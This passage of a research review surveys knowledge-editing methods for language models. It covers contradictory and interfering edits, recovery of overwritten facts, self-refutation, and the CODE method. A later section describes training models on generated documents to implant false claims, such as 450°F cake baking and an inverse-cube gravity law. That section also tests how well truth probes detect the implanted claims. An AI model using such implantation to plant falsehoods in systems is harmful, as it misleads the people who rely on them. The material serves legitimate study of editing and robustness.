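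Finally, even a model with coherent beliefs may not have learned how to revise them. Hase and colleagues reason that if a model can hold coherent beliefs, some setting of its weights should correspond to believing the new fact and everything that should follow from it. ROME may miss that setting because it changes only one matrix, in the way that least disturbs existing outputs, whereas a coherent revision might require large changes to many outputs.

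These objections make it hard to say what counts as success beyond the edited sentence, so Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right probabilities. The objections do not show that editing must fail. Some of them, such as the choice among possible worlds, are unsolved for people too, and someone who only wants to correct one answer may not need a full theory of revision.

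### Where the formulas assume one consistent world

The assumption of a single world is built into both the format of the edits and the layer. In MEMIT, a valid list of edits has only one object for each subject and relation, as if every relation had one correct answer at all times and according to all sources. The layer returns one value for each key. That value can hold several properties of a subject, but it cannot keep two conflicting answers apart unless something, such as a date, distinguishes them in the key or in later processing.

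The editor has to ensure that the new facts are consistent with each other and with the existing outputs, $V_0$, because the formulas include no check for this. $V_0$ may itself already contain contradictions from pre-training.

*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) checks for contradictions by keeping edited facts in a separate memory alongside a set of logical rules. When an edit replaces a fact, the system adds a rule that forbids the old one, and it then rejects any chain of stored facts that breaks a rule. On questions that require several facts, this check reduced contradictory answers from 25.1% to 0.5%. It catches only contradictions that follow from the stored rules, and the model can still contradict those rules in the text it then writes.

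## Editing experiments: edits that contradict each other or what the model already holds

The editing equations predict that ROME will replace an earlier edit with a later one if both have the same subject. If the subjects differ, both edits should stay in place, even when they contradict each other. Researchers have tested this on real models and asked whether contradictions also harm unrelated facts.

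### Pairs of edits in which the second should override the first

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, applied pairs of edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that were already small by the standards of the time. They used three kinds of pair:

- **Direct:** both edits change the same relation of the same subject, so the second should simply replace the first.
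- **Reverse:** the first edit makes Jacques the husband of Marie, and the second gives Jacques a different wife.
- **Composite:** the first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. Because the model also links *Hamlet* to Shakespeare, Li and colleagues expect it to conclude that *Hamlet* is in German.

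They then measured how much of the first edit the second one removed. If $p_1$ is the probability of the first edit's fact after that edit, and $p_2$ is its probability after both edits, the measure is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1}.$$

A score of 100% means that the outdated fact is gone, and 0% means that the second edit did not affect it. The table gives the results for GPT-J. MEND uses a second network to convert the gradient from ordinary training into a small change to the weights.

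| Method | Direct | Reverse | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.9% | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| MEND | 82.4% | 60.7% | 64.0% |
| ROME | 94.3% | 0.1% | 39.3% |
| MEMIT | 88.9% | −1.2% | 28.8% |

ROME and MEMIT behaved as their equations predict. They removed most of the outdated fact when the two edits shared a subject, and none of it in the reverse pairs. After a reverse pair, the model still gives Jacques as Marie's husband, although the second edit changed his wife to someone else.

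Fine-tuning removed the outdated fact much more thoroughly, but it did not always replace it with the new one. Li and colleagues also counted how often the new fact was more probable than the old one, calculating the new fact's probability both explicitly and implicitly. For reverse pairs in GPT-J, fine-tuning scored 99.6% on the explicit measure and only 4.2% on the implicit one. ROME and MEMIT scored zero on the implicit measure.

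The composite pairs are harder to judge because they are not strictly contradictory. An author who usually writes in German could have written one play in French. A model could also restore consistency by no longer linking Shakespeare to *Hamlet*. The probability of that link fell by 81% with ROME and 90% with fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues count as damage. With ROME, at least, it probably was damage rather than a reasoned revision, because the linking fact involves the subjects of both edits and ROME changes whatever shares a subject's key.

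### Undoing an edit

Li and colleagues also tested whether a second edit can undo the first. They used questions with several correct answers, such as which awards a person has received. The first edit replaced a correct answer with a false one, and the second restored the correct answer, which would ideally return the model to its original state.

In GPT-J, when the false answer was very different in meaning from the correct ones, the round trip made 97% of the *other* correct answers less probable with fine-tuning, 79% with ROME and 72% with MEMIT. This measure counts even tiny decreases, and random changes would lower about half of the probabilities, so only the excess over 50% is clear evidence of harm.

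The contradiction between the two edits may not be what caused the harm. ROME and MEMIT search for a value that makes one chosen answer likely, and nothing in the search protects the person's other awards. When Li and colleagues used MEMIT to write three correct answers at once, the share of other answers that became less likely fell from 72% to 4%. Part of this improvement is automatic, because some of the measured answers were now targets of the edit. The edits' success rate also fell, from 99.7% to 80.3%.

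### Several facts about one subject

Edits can also interfere with each other even when they are compatible. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called S2RKE, with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects. That is an average of 4.9 edits per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact, a widely used collection of false facts for testing editing methods. In one example, the edits give a basketball player called James a new team and a new citizenship, which could both be true.

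Duan and colleagues compared a set of edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. They ran each test 30 times on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a refinement of MEMIT) did substantially worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and a third method showed little difference but were less effective overall.

The researchers varied whether the last edit in a sequence had the same subject as the first, to find out which edits scored lower. The first edit scored much lower when the subjects matched. In GPT-J, MEMIT's keys for two facts about the same subject were also almost identical, which fits the explanation that the later edit overwrites the earlier one.

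Neither the number of edits nor a clash with pre-training can explain these results, because both groups had the same number of edits and every edit replaced an existing fact with a false one. The harm was also confined to the edited subjects. When Duan and colleagues raised the number of edits per subject from one to three while keeping the total constant, MEMIT's success in GPT-J fell, but its effects on neighbouring facts and on the model's general fluency barely changed.

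In *FABLE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a harder case, in which a model must learn two conflicting descriptions of one subject at the same time. Their editing method, also called FABLE, writes whole passages into a model. It first uses questions and answers to store a passage's individual facts in a few early layers, then adjusts a later layer so that the model can reproduce the passage.

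The researchers made 100 examples by hand and tested them on Llama 3 8B. The overlap between the model's text and the target was 97.8% for ordinary passages and 93.0% for these examples. When answering specific questions, the model recalled 53.3% of key phrases from ordinary passages and 49.6% from the examples.

FABLE's design may help explain why these declines are small. It makes its changes at the last token of the question instead of the subject, so two facts about one subject need not share a key. When Wang and colleagues moved the changes to the subject's last token, recall of key phrases on ordinary passages fell from 53.3% to 42.4%.

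The test is too limited to show that FABLE handles contradictions well. Its scores measure how much of the text the model can reproduce, not which description it would present as correct or whether it would point out the conflict. The conflicting examples also required the model to learn two descriptions instead of one, and the researchers did not test other methods on them.

### Contradictions and unrelated facts

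In all these experiments, the main damage was to facts closely connected with the edits. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found that contradictions can also destroy a model's knowledge of unrelated facts. The researchers trained GPT-2 small on 2,000 facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 new facts left its accuracy on the original 2,000 at about 93%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 statements that contradicted the new facts reduced it to 18.2%, although none of the statements concerned the original 2,000.

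The two sets of updates were the same size, so their number cannot explain the difference. Longer training might explain it, because the model needed twice as many passes through the data to learn the contradictory statements. Clemente and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with LoRA, a technique that trains small matrices added to the network, and used the same training settings for both sets. The model learned fewer of the contradictory updates this time, but they still destroyed its knowledge of the original facts.

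The researchers also tried to keep the updates away from stored knowledge by changing only the neurons that earlier training had used least. With new facts, this kept accuracy on the original facts above 98%. With 1,000 contradictory statements and 8,000 adjustable neurons, that accuracy fell to 21.8%, and the model learned only 28.3% of the statements. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J showed the same contrast between new and contradictory facts.

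The conditions still differ in timing, because the contradictory statements came after the model had learned the 1,000 new facts that served as the comparison group. Another set of new facts introduced at that same stage would have been a closer match.

Clemente and colleagues also report serious damage from as few as 10 contradictions. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on the original facts, and the second is the share of contradictory statements the model learned.

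| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7% / 100% | 23.8% / 99.8% | 18.2% / 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning of the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the update | 59.6% / 98.8% | 54.2% / 96.9% | 19.9% / 99.6% |
| ROME | 89.1% / 24.0% | 43.1% / 30.0% | 15.2% / 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% / 0.0% | 97.6% / 0.4% | 60.5% / 19.8% |

After full fine-tuning on only 10 or 100 contradictions, the model failed on roughly 76% to 89% of the original facts. But the researchers did not train the model on only 10 or 100 *new* facts for comparison, so these results cannot show that contradiction was the cause. Ten statements did more harm than a thousand, which suggests that repeated training on a tiny set of examples may itself be harmful.

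The experiments with ROME and MEMIT also lack a comparison with new facts. MEMIT preserved nearly everything after 100 contradictions, but mostly because it changed almost nothing. It has done far better on the larger GPT-J, so its settings here may not have suited such a small model. The evidence that contradictions are especially destructive therefore covers only fine-tuning, including LoRA and the versions restricted to certain neurons, not locate-then-edit methods.

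### Detecting a contradiction before the update

If contradictory updates are dangerous, it would help to recognise them in advance. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to label statements as familiar, new or contradictory. They ran each statement through the model to get its activations and gradients, which show how training on the statement would change the model, but did not update the model. The classifiers received summary statistics of the activations and gradients in each layer, such as averages and extremes.

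The best classifier was right 99.5% of the time for GPT-2 small fine-tuned on the familiar facts, and about 95% of the time for the original pre-trained model. A classifier that used only the model's output probabilities was right 98.3% of the time for the pre-trained model. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

These tests were relatively easy. Another language model wrote the new facts about imaginary people and places, such as a "Floating Academia of Zephyria", so a classifier could recognise many of them by their strange names. The contradictory statements replaced one answer with another, which a model can notice without reasoning. It is much harder to recognise that "Canberra is Australia's capital" conflicts with an earlier edit about Sydney, or that three separately plausible facts cannot all be true.

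The detector also compares a statement with what the model has learned, not with the truth. It would flag a correction to a popular misconception just as it would a falsehood, so someone would still have to decide which claim to accept. Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping both claims, each with its context, instead of overwriting one, but did not build a system that does this.

### Damage that the usual tests miss

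Even one edit can have effects that the standard tests miss. In one example, Gu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit a model so that it would give Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidency as 2022 to 2025. When they asked about his presidency, the model's answer described this as a trick question and gave his term as 1933 to 1945. The edit still received full marks because the usual scoring checks individual tokens rather than the whole answer.

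To look for such problems systematically, Gu and colleagues wrote six rewordings of each question and had the model answer each one five times. They converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, then measured how much the answers varied, both within a single wording and between wordings. Their uncertainty score $U$ is the average of these two kinds of variation, and they report its relative change,

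$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}.$$

Uncertainty rose for every combination of model, method and dataset. In Llama 3 8B, a single edit raised it by 44% to 58% with ROME and by 24% to 49% with AlphaEdit, depending on the dataset.

Gu and colleagues also had people rate answers to 20 edited questions and related questions on a scale from 0 to 5. After editing, the average rating fell by 12% with AlphaEdit, 18% with MEMIT and 22% with ROME, while uncertainty rose by 35%, 43% and 54% respectively. This supports their measure, though three methods and 20 questions are a small sample. Before editing, the answers in the ROME comparison were also rated about a point lower than the others, so the comparison may not have been fair.

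Damaged weights cannot fully explain the increase. IKE, one of the methods tested, edits through examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, yet uncertainty still rose by 16% to 79%. Some of the added uncertainty could be reasonable, since the model has learned one answer and then receives a contradictory claim without a source.

It is unclear from these results whether contradiction causes the rise in uncertainty. If it were the main cause, editing in false facts should raise uncertainty more than editing in recent facts, some of which only add information. It did in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, where false facts raised uncertainty by 43% to 86% and recent facts by 12% to 22%. In Llama 3, however, recent facts raised it more with all three locate-then-edit methods.

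### Contradiction or accumulated interference?

Interference between edits does not require a contradiction at all. Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, explain it by the way a network stores more facts than it has dimensions. The keys of different facts then cannot all be at right angles, a condition known as superposition. Extending ROME's formula to $n$ successive edits, they find that the total disturbance to an unrelated fact $j$ is

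$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i .$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes to the output for its own subject. The overlap $p(k_i,k_j)$ is the share of that change that spreads to fact $j$, and it equals 1 when the two keys are identical.

Small overlaps between edits and unrelated facts can add up. Suppose each edit makes a change of length 4 and overlaps with an unrelated fact by 0.01, so that one edit disturbs the fact by 0.04. If 100 such edits push in the same direction, the total disturbance is 4, as large as an edit aimed at the fact itself, but if they push in random directions, they mostly cancel and the total is about 0.4.

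Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps among 128 facts in several families of models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most overlaps were close to zero, but every layer of every model examined had some that were much larger. Overlaps were smaller in larger models, so these should tolerate more edits.

Gu and colleagues found a related effect when they tried to protect five unrelated entities while editing Llama 2 with ROME. As they increased the weight on protection, the number of steps ROME needed to find its new value rose from 21 to 371. With still more weight, ROME failed to finish within 1,000 steps. Making an edit can therefore conflict with preserving other knowledge, even when the facts are compatible.

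The formula has no separate term for contradiction, but contradiction can affect both of its factors. Two edits with the same key have an overlap of 1, which accounts for both the direct pairs that Li and colleagues tested and the compatible edits in S2RKE.

Contradictions can also require larger changes. In the Space Needle example, writing the value for London, $(0,4)$, into an empty layer takes a change of length 4. If the layer already returns the value for Paris, $(4,0)$, the change is $(-4,4)$, with length about 5.7. Every fact with an overlapping key is then disturbed about 41% more. This might contribute to the damage that Clemente and colleagues found, but it seems too small to explain a drop from 93% to 18% by itself. The formula also describes changes to one matrix, whereas full fine-tuning changes the whole network.

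The studies differ in how well they can separate these causes.

| Experiment | Comparison | Same number of edits? | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, pairs of edits | Direct, reverse and composite pairs | Yes | Whether an outdated edit survives, but not whether contradiction harms unrelated facts |
| Duan and colleagues | Same subject and different subjects | Yes | The effect of shared keys from the effect of many edits |
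| Wang and colleagues | One description and two conflicting ones | No | Neither cause |
| Clemente and colleagues, 1,000 updates | New and contradictory facts | Yes | Contradiction from the number of updates, for fine-tuning |
| Clemente and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT | Different numbers of contradictions | No | Neither cause |
| Gu and colleagues | Before and after one edit | Yes | The effect of one edit from accumulation, but not from contradiction |

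The same difficulty affects most tests of repeated editing. Standard benchmarks replace true facts with false ones, so each additional edit also adds a contradiction. For example, Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's locality score fell, but either the number of edits or the contradictions could have caused the fall.

A cleaner experiment would use ROME or MEMIT to write the same number of facts about invented people and about people the model already knows, with the two sets matched for key overlap and size of change. If the contradictory edits still damaged unrelated facts more, superposition alone could not explain the difference.

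## Editing experiments: whether a new fact carries through to what follows from it

An edit can pass the usual tests and still be shallow. A sceptical hypothesis is that editing only makes certain words more likely after certain kinds of prompt, without changing the model's representation of the world. A model edited in this way would output that the Space Needle is in Paris, but its directions for getting there might still include Seattle's monorail. If editing changed the representation, the directions would change too.

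Two early sets of questions test whether a new fact carries through to its consequences. The questions in MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) combine an edited fact with one or more others, such as which language people speak in the country where the Space Needle stands. Those in RippleEdits (Cohen et al.) cover facts closely related to the edited one. On both, edited models often gave the new fact but not its consequences. Hase and colleagues point out that these consequences follow with certainty, whereas many others are only probable. For example, learning that someone studied architecture makes it likely that she is an architect.

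### A test with exact probabilities

To know how far a model should change its answers in such cases, Hase and colleagues invented a world with known rules. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated 204 million tokens of text in a simple artificial language, with sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". The corpus has ten such sentences for each fact, at least six of them correct. Some facts depend on others. For example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship.

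The standard of comparison is an ideal reasoner that counts sentences and applies the rules of probability. If $u$ stands for each school that a person $s$ might have attended, the probability of an occupation $o$ is

$$P(o \mid s) = \sum_u P(o \mid u)\,P(u \mid s).$$

Suppose eight of the ten sentences say that Green attended school A and two say school B, and that 70% of A's graduates but only 10% of B's are architects. If we ignore a small correction for limited data, the probability that Green is an architect is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. The ideal reasoner treats an edit as additional sentences, and the experimenter can add just enough of them to make the new answer 95% probable, which here takes 150 more sentences for school B. The probability that Green is an architect falls to $0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.13$, so the ideal reasoner would probably name another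 occupation.

Hase and colleagues trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this corpus until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts. They then edited the model by using LoRA to train its feed-forward layers on the new sentence for 40 steps, a method they describe as very similar to ROME. The table covers the edits that change the ideal reasoner's answer about a dependent fact, such as the person's occupation.

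| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on the dependent fact | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on the same relation for another person | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Average error in the probability of the dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |

When an edit changes the correct answer about a dependent fact, a model that kept its old answers would score close to zero. Over all edits, including those that leave the dependent answer unchanged, accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 0.93 to 0.76. In one case, an edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, which in this world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the university but did not change the occupation. It also still did not rate the sentence about her new university as true when asked directly whether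 it was true.

These results fit the sceptical hypothesis closely, but they come from one editing method and a very small model. The model had memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", apparently without learning what those words mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The corpus also stated people's occupations directly, so the model never needed to work out a person's occupation from their school.

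The ideal reasoner predicts Green's occupation from his school alone, and uses the sentences about his own occupation only as evidence about that school's graduates in general. A human reader might not follow this rule, because someone who had read six times that Green was an architect could reasonably still believe it after learning that he had studied elsewhere. The score of 0.01 therefore shows that the model did not apply the rules of the invented world, which is a stricter test than whether it reasoned as sensibly as a person.

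### Edits that link a name to a word

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine locate-then-edit methods on models about a hundred times larger. They suspected that these methods create a shortcut that links a name directly to the new answer, so that the words in between have little effect. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then had the edited model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the edit had conveyed the meaning of the sentence, the model should now avoid "English".

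The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after AlphaEdit had written 2,000 facts from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

The link also formed when the edit itself contained the negation. After AlphaEdit wrote CounterFact statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" into the model, the model gave the negated answer, such as "English", in 83.0% of cases when the prompt ended in "is".

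There are possible explanations other than a shortcut. If the model still treated French as Darrieux's language, it could correctly answer that the language is not English. Or the model may handle "not" poorly even for facts it learned in pre-training, in which case we would learn little about editing from the test. Results for unedited models would help separate these explanations, but the main results do not include them.

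Another test avoids negation by asking whether the edited statement is true or false. After AlphaEdit wrote new CounterFact facts into Qwen2.5 7B, the model produced the new answer for 86.0% of them but answered only 31.2% of the true-or-false questions correctly. The other eight methods scored between 27% and 38% on these questions. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models may well have judged the statements by the old facts.

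Wiki-Counterfact is an exception. None of the nine methods made Llama give the new answer after "is not" more than about 8% of the time on this dataset, although edit success was also lower. Locate-then-edit methods therefore don't always make the model give the new answer regardless of the rest of the sentence. Liu and colleagues see a trade-off between strongly pushing the model towards an answer and preserving the meaning of the prompt, but they did not isolate what makes this dataset different.

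### Recovering the old answer

If an edit leaves the model's old knowledge in place, it should be possible to get the old answers back. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) recovered the old answers for most edits made by ROME and MEMIT. They used a mask that sets certain weights in the edited layer to zero and keeps the rest. They trained it to select weights whose removal would make the old answer more probable than the new one again across 3,000 edits. They then tested the same mask on 1,700 edits not used in training.

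The researchers tried this with GPT-2 XL, a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights. On the unseen edits, the old answer was more likely than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases after masking, compared with 0% to 7% before. In 60% to 78% of cases, the masked model's top prediction was the same as before the edit. A mask of zeros and ones, trained on facts about other subjects, could hardly have supplied these answers, so the information must have survived elsewhere in the network.

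Holmov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer push towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as the unedited layer pushed towards the old one. The attention parts of later layers then amplified this signal, while the later feed-forward parts contributed much as before. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most of its edits depended on the masked weights.

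An edited model can keep the old fact, as long as it uses the new one when it infers other facts. Someone who learns that a colleague has moved house does not forget the old address, and a good model should be able to answer questions about where a building used to be. Holmov and colleagues suggest that ROME and MEMIT fail to change related facts because they suppress the old fact without replacing it. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test related facts or examine AlphaEdit.

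### Stating a fact and then denying it

An edited model can also return to the old fact without a mask, if it writes more than a few words. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which first answers Rome and then corrects itself to Paris. Their self-refutation rate is the share of answers that assert the new fact and then deny it, as identified by another language model.

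The researchers asked about each edited fact directly. They also asked a second question that gave both the old and the new answer and told the model to describe the subject before choosing. On Llama 3.1 8B, self-refutation rates on the direct questions alone were 4% to 29%, depending on the method. When the researchers counted a denial in response to either question, the rate was about 30% for AlphaEdit and 47% for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA.

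Li and colleagues argue that the fault lies in writing isolated facts, however well a method does it. As evidence, they forced an unedited Qwen2.5 7B to begin its answer with the new fact and then let it continue. It contradicted the opening 95.6% of the time. This shows less than they claim, because the model still held the old fact, and an accurate model should correct a false opening. The result shows how strongly the old knowledge influences the answer, but not that every edit must fail to overcome it.

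In the same experiment, the rate fell from 95.6% to 6.6% when the prompt included a short story explaining how the new fact had come about. For example, the tower might have been dismantled and moved to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. Paris is then where the tower used to be, so the old fact no longer conflicts with the new one.

### Training a model on the reason for a change

Li and colleagues turned this finding into an editing method called CODE, which teaches a model to answer as if it had the story in its prompt. The original model with the story serves as a teacher, and a copy without the story is the student. Training has two stages:

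1. The teacher writes several lines of reasoning for a question about the edited fact. The researchers keep the one that makes the new answer most probable and train the student to reproduce it.
2. The student writes its own answers. At each token, training moves its probabilities closer to those that the teacher would give at the same point.

With $q$ for the question, $N$ for the story, $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, the second stage minimises

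$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid q, N, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big).$$

The student learns from answers it wrote itself, so it also gets practice in the situations where the old fact would otherwise return.

The table compares methods on Qwen2.5 7B, using invented changes from MQuAKE and questions that combine two facts. CaKE, an existing method, trains the model on extra questions involving the edited fact. Li and colleagues also ran a version of CODE with comparable extra questions.

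| Method | Two-fact questions answered correctly | Self-refutation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.5% | not applicable |
| MEMIT | 31.3% | 29.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| CaKE | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| CODE | 75.3% | 5.8% |
| CODE with additional questions | 77.3% | 2.2% |
| CODE without the story | 62.0% | 54.4% |

On edits drawn from three-fact questions, the version of CODE with additional questions had a self-refutation rate of 1.8%, the lowest for any edits other than real changes. Without additional questions, CODE's rates ranged from 4.4% to 11.9% across both models. On real changes, such as new office-holders, the rate was as low as 0.5%.

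A model can use a new fact in reasoning and still deny it when asked for details. Editing with CaKE led the model to answer more two-fact questions correctly than editing with CODE did, but also to refute itself about five times as often. Removing the story from CODE lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 13 points but raised its self-refutation rate to 54.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the story mattered for both accuracy and self-refutation, and without it accuracy on two-fact questions dropped from 67.0% to 14.8%.

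The method suits facts that have changed better than facts a model always had wrong. If a model gives the wrong birthplace for a historical figure, no event changed the birthplace, and inventing one would add another falsehood. An honest explanation might describe how the mistake arose, but Li and colleagues did not test such explanations.

### Training on thousands of documents

Another approach is to describe the new fact in many documents and continue training the model on them. Slocum and colleagues used this method to test whether a source's credibility matters. They also compared it with AlphaEdit and prompting on 24 false claims, again with Llama 3.3. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. A language model then used this description to generate the documents, including news articles, textbook passages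 and academic papers. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive instructions and kept the most effective one.

One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the edited model would use this claim, the researchers asked it for smart oven code, safety procedures for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the claim should affect the estimate even though the budget question does not mention baking temperatures.

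Both prompting and training on documents usually made the model rely on the false claim in such tasks, but AlphaEdit largely failed to do so. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break each description into single sentences with a subject and an object, and some claims are hard to split this way. Writing many more sentences for each claim did not consistently improve the results.

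When the researchers challenged the claim, the prompted model often gave it up, but the model trained on documents usually kept it. The researchers told each model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model trained on documents sometimes tried to persuade the other model with details from the documents. It also gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

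More reasoning did not help models reject the false claims implanted in them. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning while looking for contradictions. Its adherence to the claims hardly changed. In at most about 10% of cases, a model began by accepting a claim and ended by rejecting it, or the reverse. Across several model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models adhered to the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

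Results from truth probes were more mixed. Ordinary probes tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. Since prompted models stopped asserting the claims so easily, this result alone is not good evidence of a lasting change. The researchers therefore implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an eight-billion-parameter Llama and trained new probes to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training cutoff and three of the five dated shortly before it.

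A model may still treat an implanted claim as true even when a probe can pick it out. The generated documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

### Why some claims stay brittle

Training on documents worked least well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. After this training, a model used the cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues had more success with subtler falsehoods, such as the claim that children dream in black and white.

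A claim's initial plausibility, measured as the probability of the false answer before training, explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility predicted this variation less well.

A likely reason is that basic facts are connected to far more of what a model has learned. The inverse-square law underlies what it has learned about orbits, tides and satellites, and training on thousands of documents about an inverse-cube law leaves most of that in place. A question about any of those subjects can bring back the original law. An invented decision by a golfer in 2022, by contrast, contradicts little beyond a few news reports. On this account, a claim added by training is brittle, much like an isolated edit, to the extent that the training leaves its contradictions unresolved.

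The model still adopted all but the most implausible claims when every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. It could recognise the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Training failed for all claims only when the researchers used conversations in which an instruction told the model to *pretend* the claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model answered as it had before training.

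This contrast bears on the idea that a network simulates many speakers. The conversations repeated the false claim many times, but the model could link it to a role, and the claim did not carry over to the model's ordinary answers. A warning evidently did not create a separate role. Training on documents therefore changes what the assistant says in its usual character, unless the training assigns the claim to someone else.

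### Results that point the other way

Two other studies found that training on documents can leave related answers unchanged. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used documents about three very implausible claims and measured the effect with truth probes. In a three-billion-parameter Llama, the average score of statements that the claims make more likely rose by 0.27, 0.05 and 0.10 for the three claims. In an eight-billion-parameter version, that average fell slightly for two claims and rose by 0.16 for the third, even though the implanted claim's own score rose all three times.

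These numbers are hard to interpret because nobody knows how large the changes should have been. For example, one statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, and the discovery of a new dwarf planet makes that only slightly more likely. Each average also covers just 20 statements. The study is a reason to be cautious about how evenly an implanted claim spreads, but it does not outweigh behavioural tests on a much larger model.

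*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. Training on them changed the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to more distant questions or its behaviour in practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a practical task. The documents covered topics people disagree about, whereas a recipe uses a baking temperature directly. A model may apply an implanted fact wherever a task needs it without changing its attitudes to match.

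### Which edits fit the sceptical hypothesis

The hypothesis is a good approximation for the standard locate-then-edit methods, but even for them it is not literally true. MEMIT and AlphaEdit raised Qwen's accuracy on two-fact questions from 1.5% to 31.3%, so their edits sometimes affected more than the edited sentence. We would expect this if the model sometimes works out an answer by first retrieving the edited fact. But most consequences of the edits did not carry through, many models' longer outputs contradicted the new fact, and ROME and MEMIT left most of the old answers recoverable.

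A persuasive instruction in the prompt changes far more than one string, since the model also uses the claim in code, estimates and advice. But the change lasts only while the instruction is there and nobody challenges it, so the model's underlying picture of the world appears to stay the same.

Results from training large models on many documents refute the hypothesis for plausible claims, because an account based on one string and one kind of prompt cannot explain all of them. The model applied such claims in tasks that did not mention them and defended them under pressure. For some recent events, even specially trained probes could not tell the claims from facts.

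The size of the change to the weights does not explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues repeated their training with LoRA matrices of rank one, the most restricted kind, which Hase and colleagues had also used. One pass through the documents then worked poorly, but ten passes implanted the claims strongly. The content of the training documents seems to matter more. The original documents showed each claim at work in many settings. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with 40,000 rewordings of the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones, which required it to use the claim rather than repeat it.

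The varied documents may also have stated some of the consequences directly. The language model that wrote them could work out what would follow from hotter ovens, so the documents may already have covered kitchen safety at 450°F. This is less likely for remote effects, such as the change in one model's estimate of how easily astronomers find planets around other stars after it was trained on the false law of gravity. To separate learned consequences from inferred ones, researchers would have to remove every mention of a consequence from the documents and check whether the trained model still reached it.

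## Facts that differ by time or source, and methods that keep both versions

An explanation of how a fact changed lets a model treat the old answer as formerly true instead of as a contradiction of the new one. Many contradictions between bare triples have an explanation, such as an office changing hands, two sources disagreeing, or a question having several right answers.

### Conflicts that are not errors

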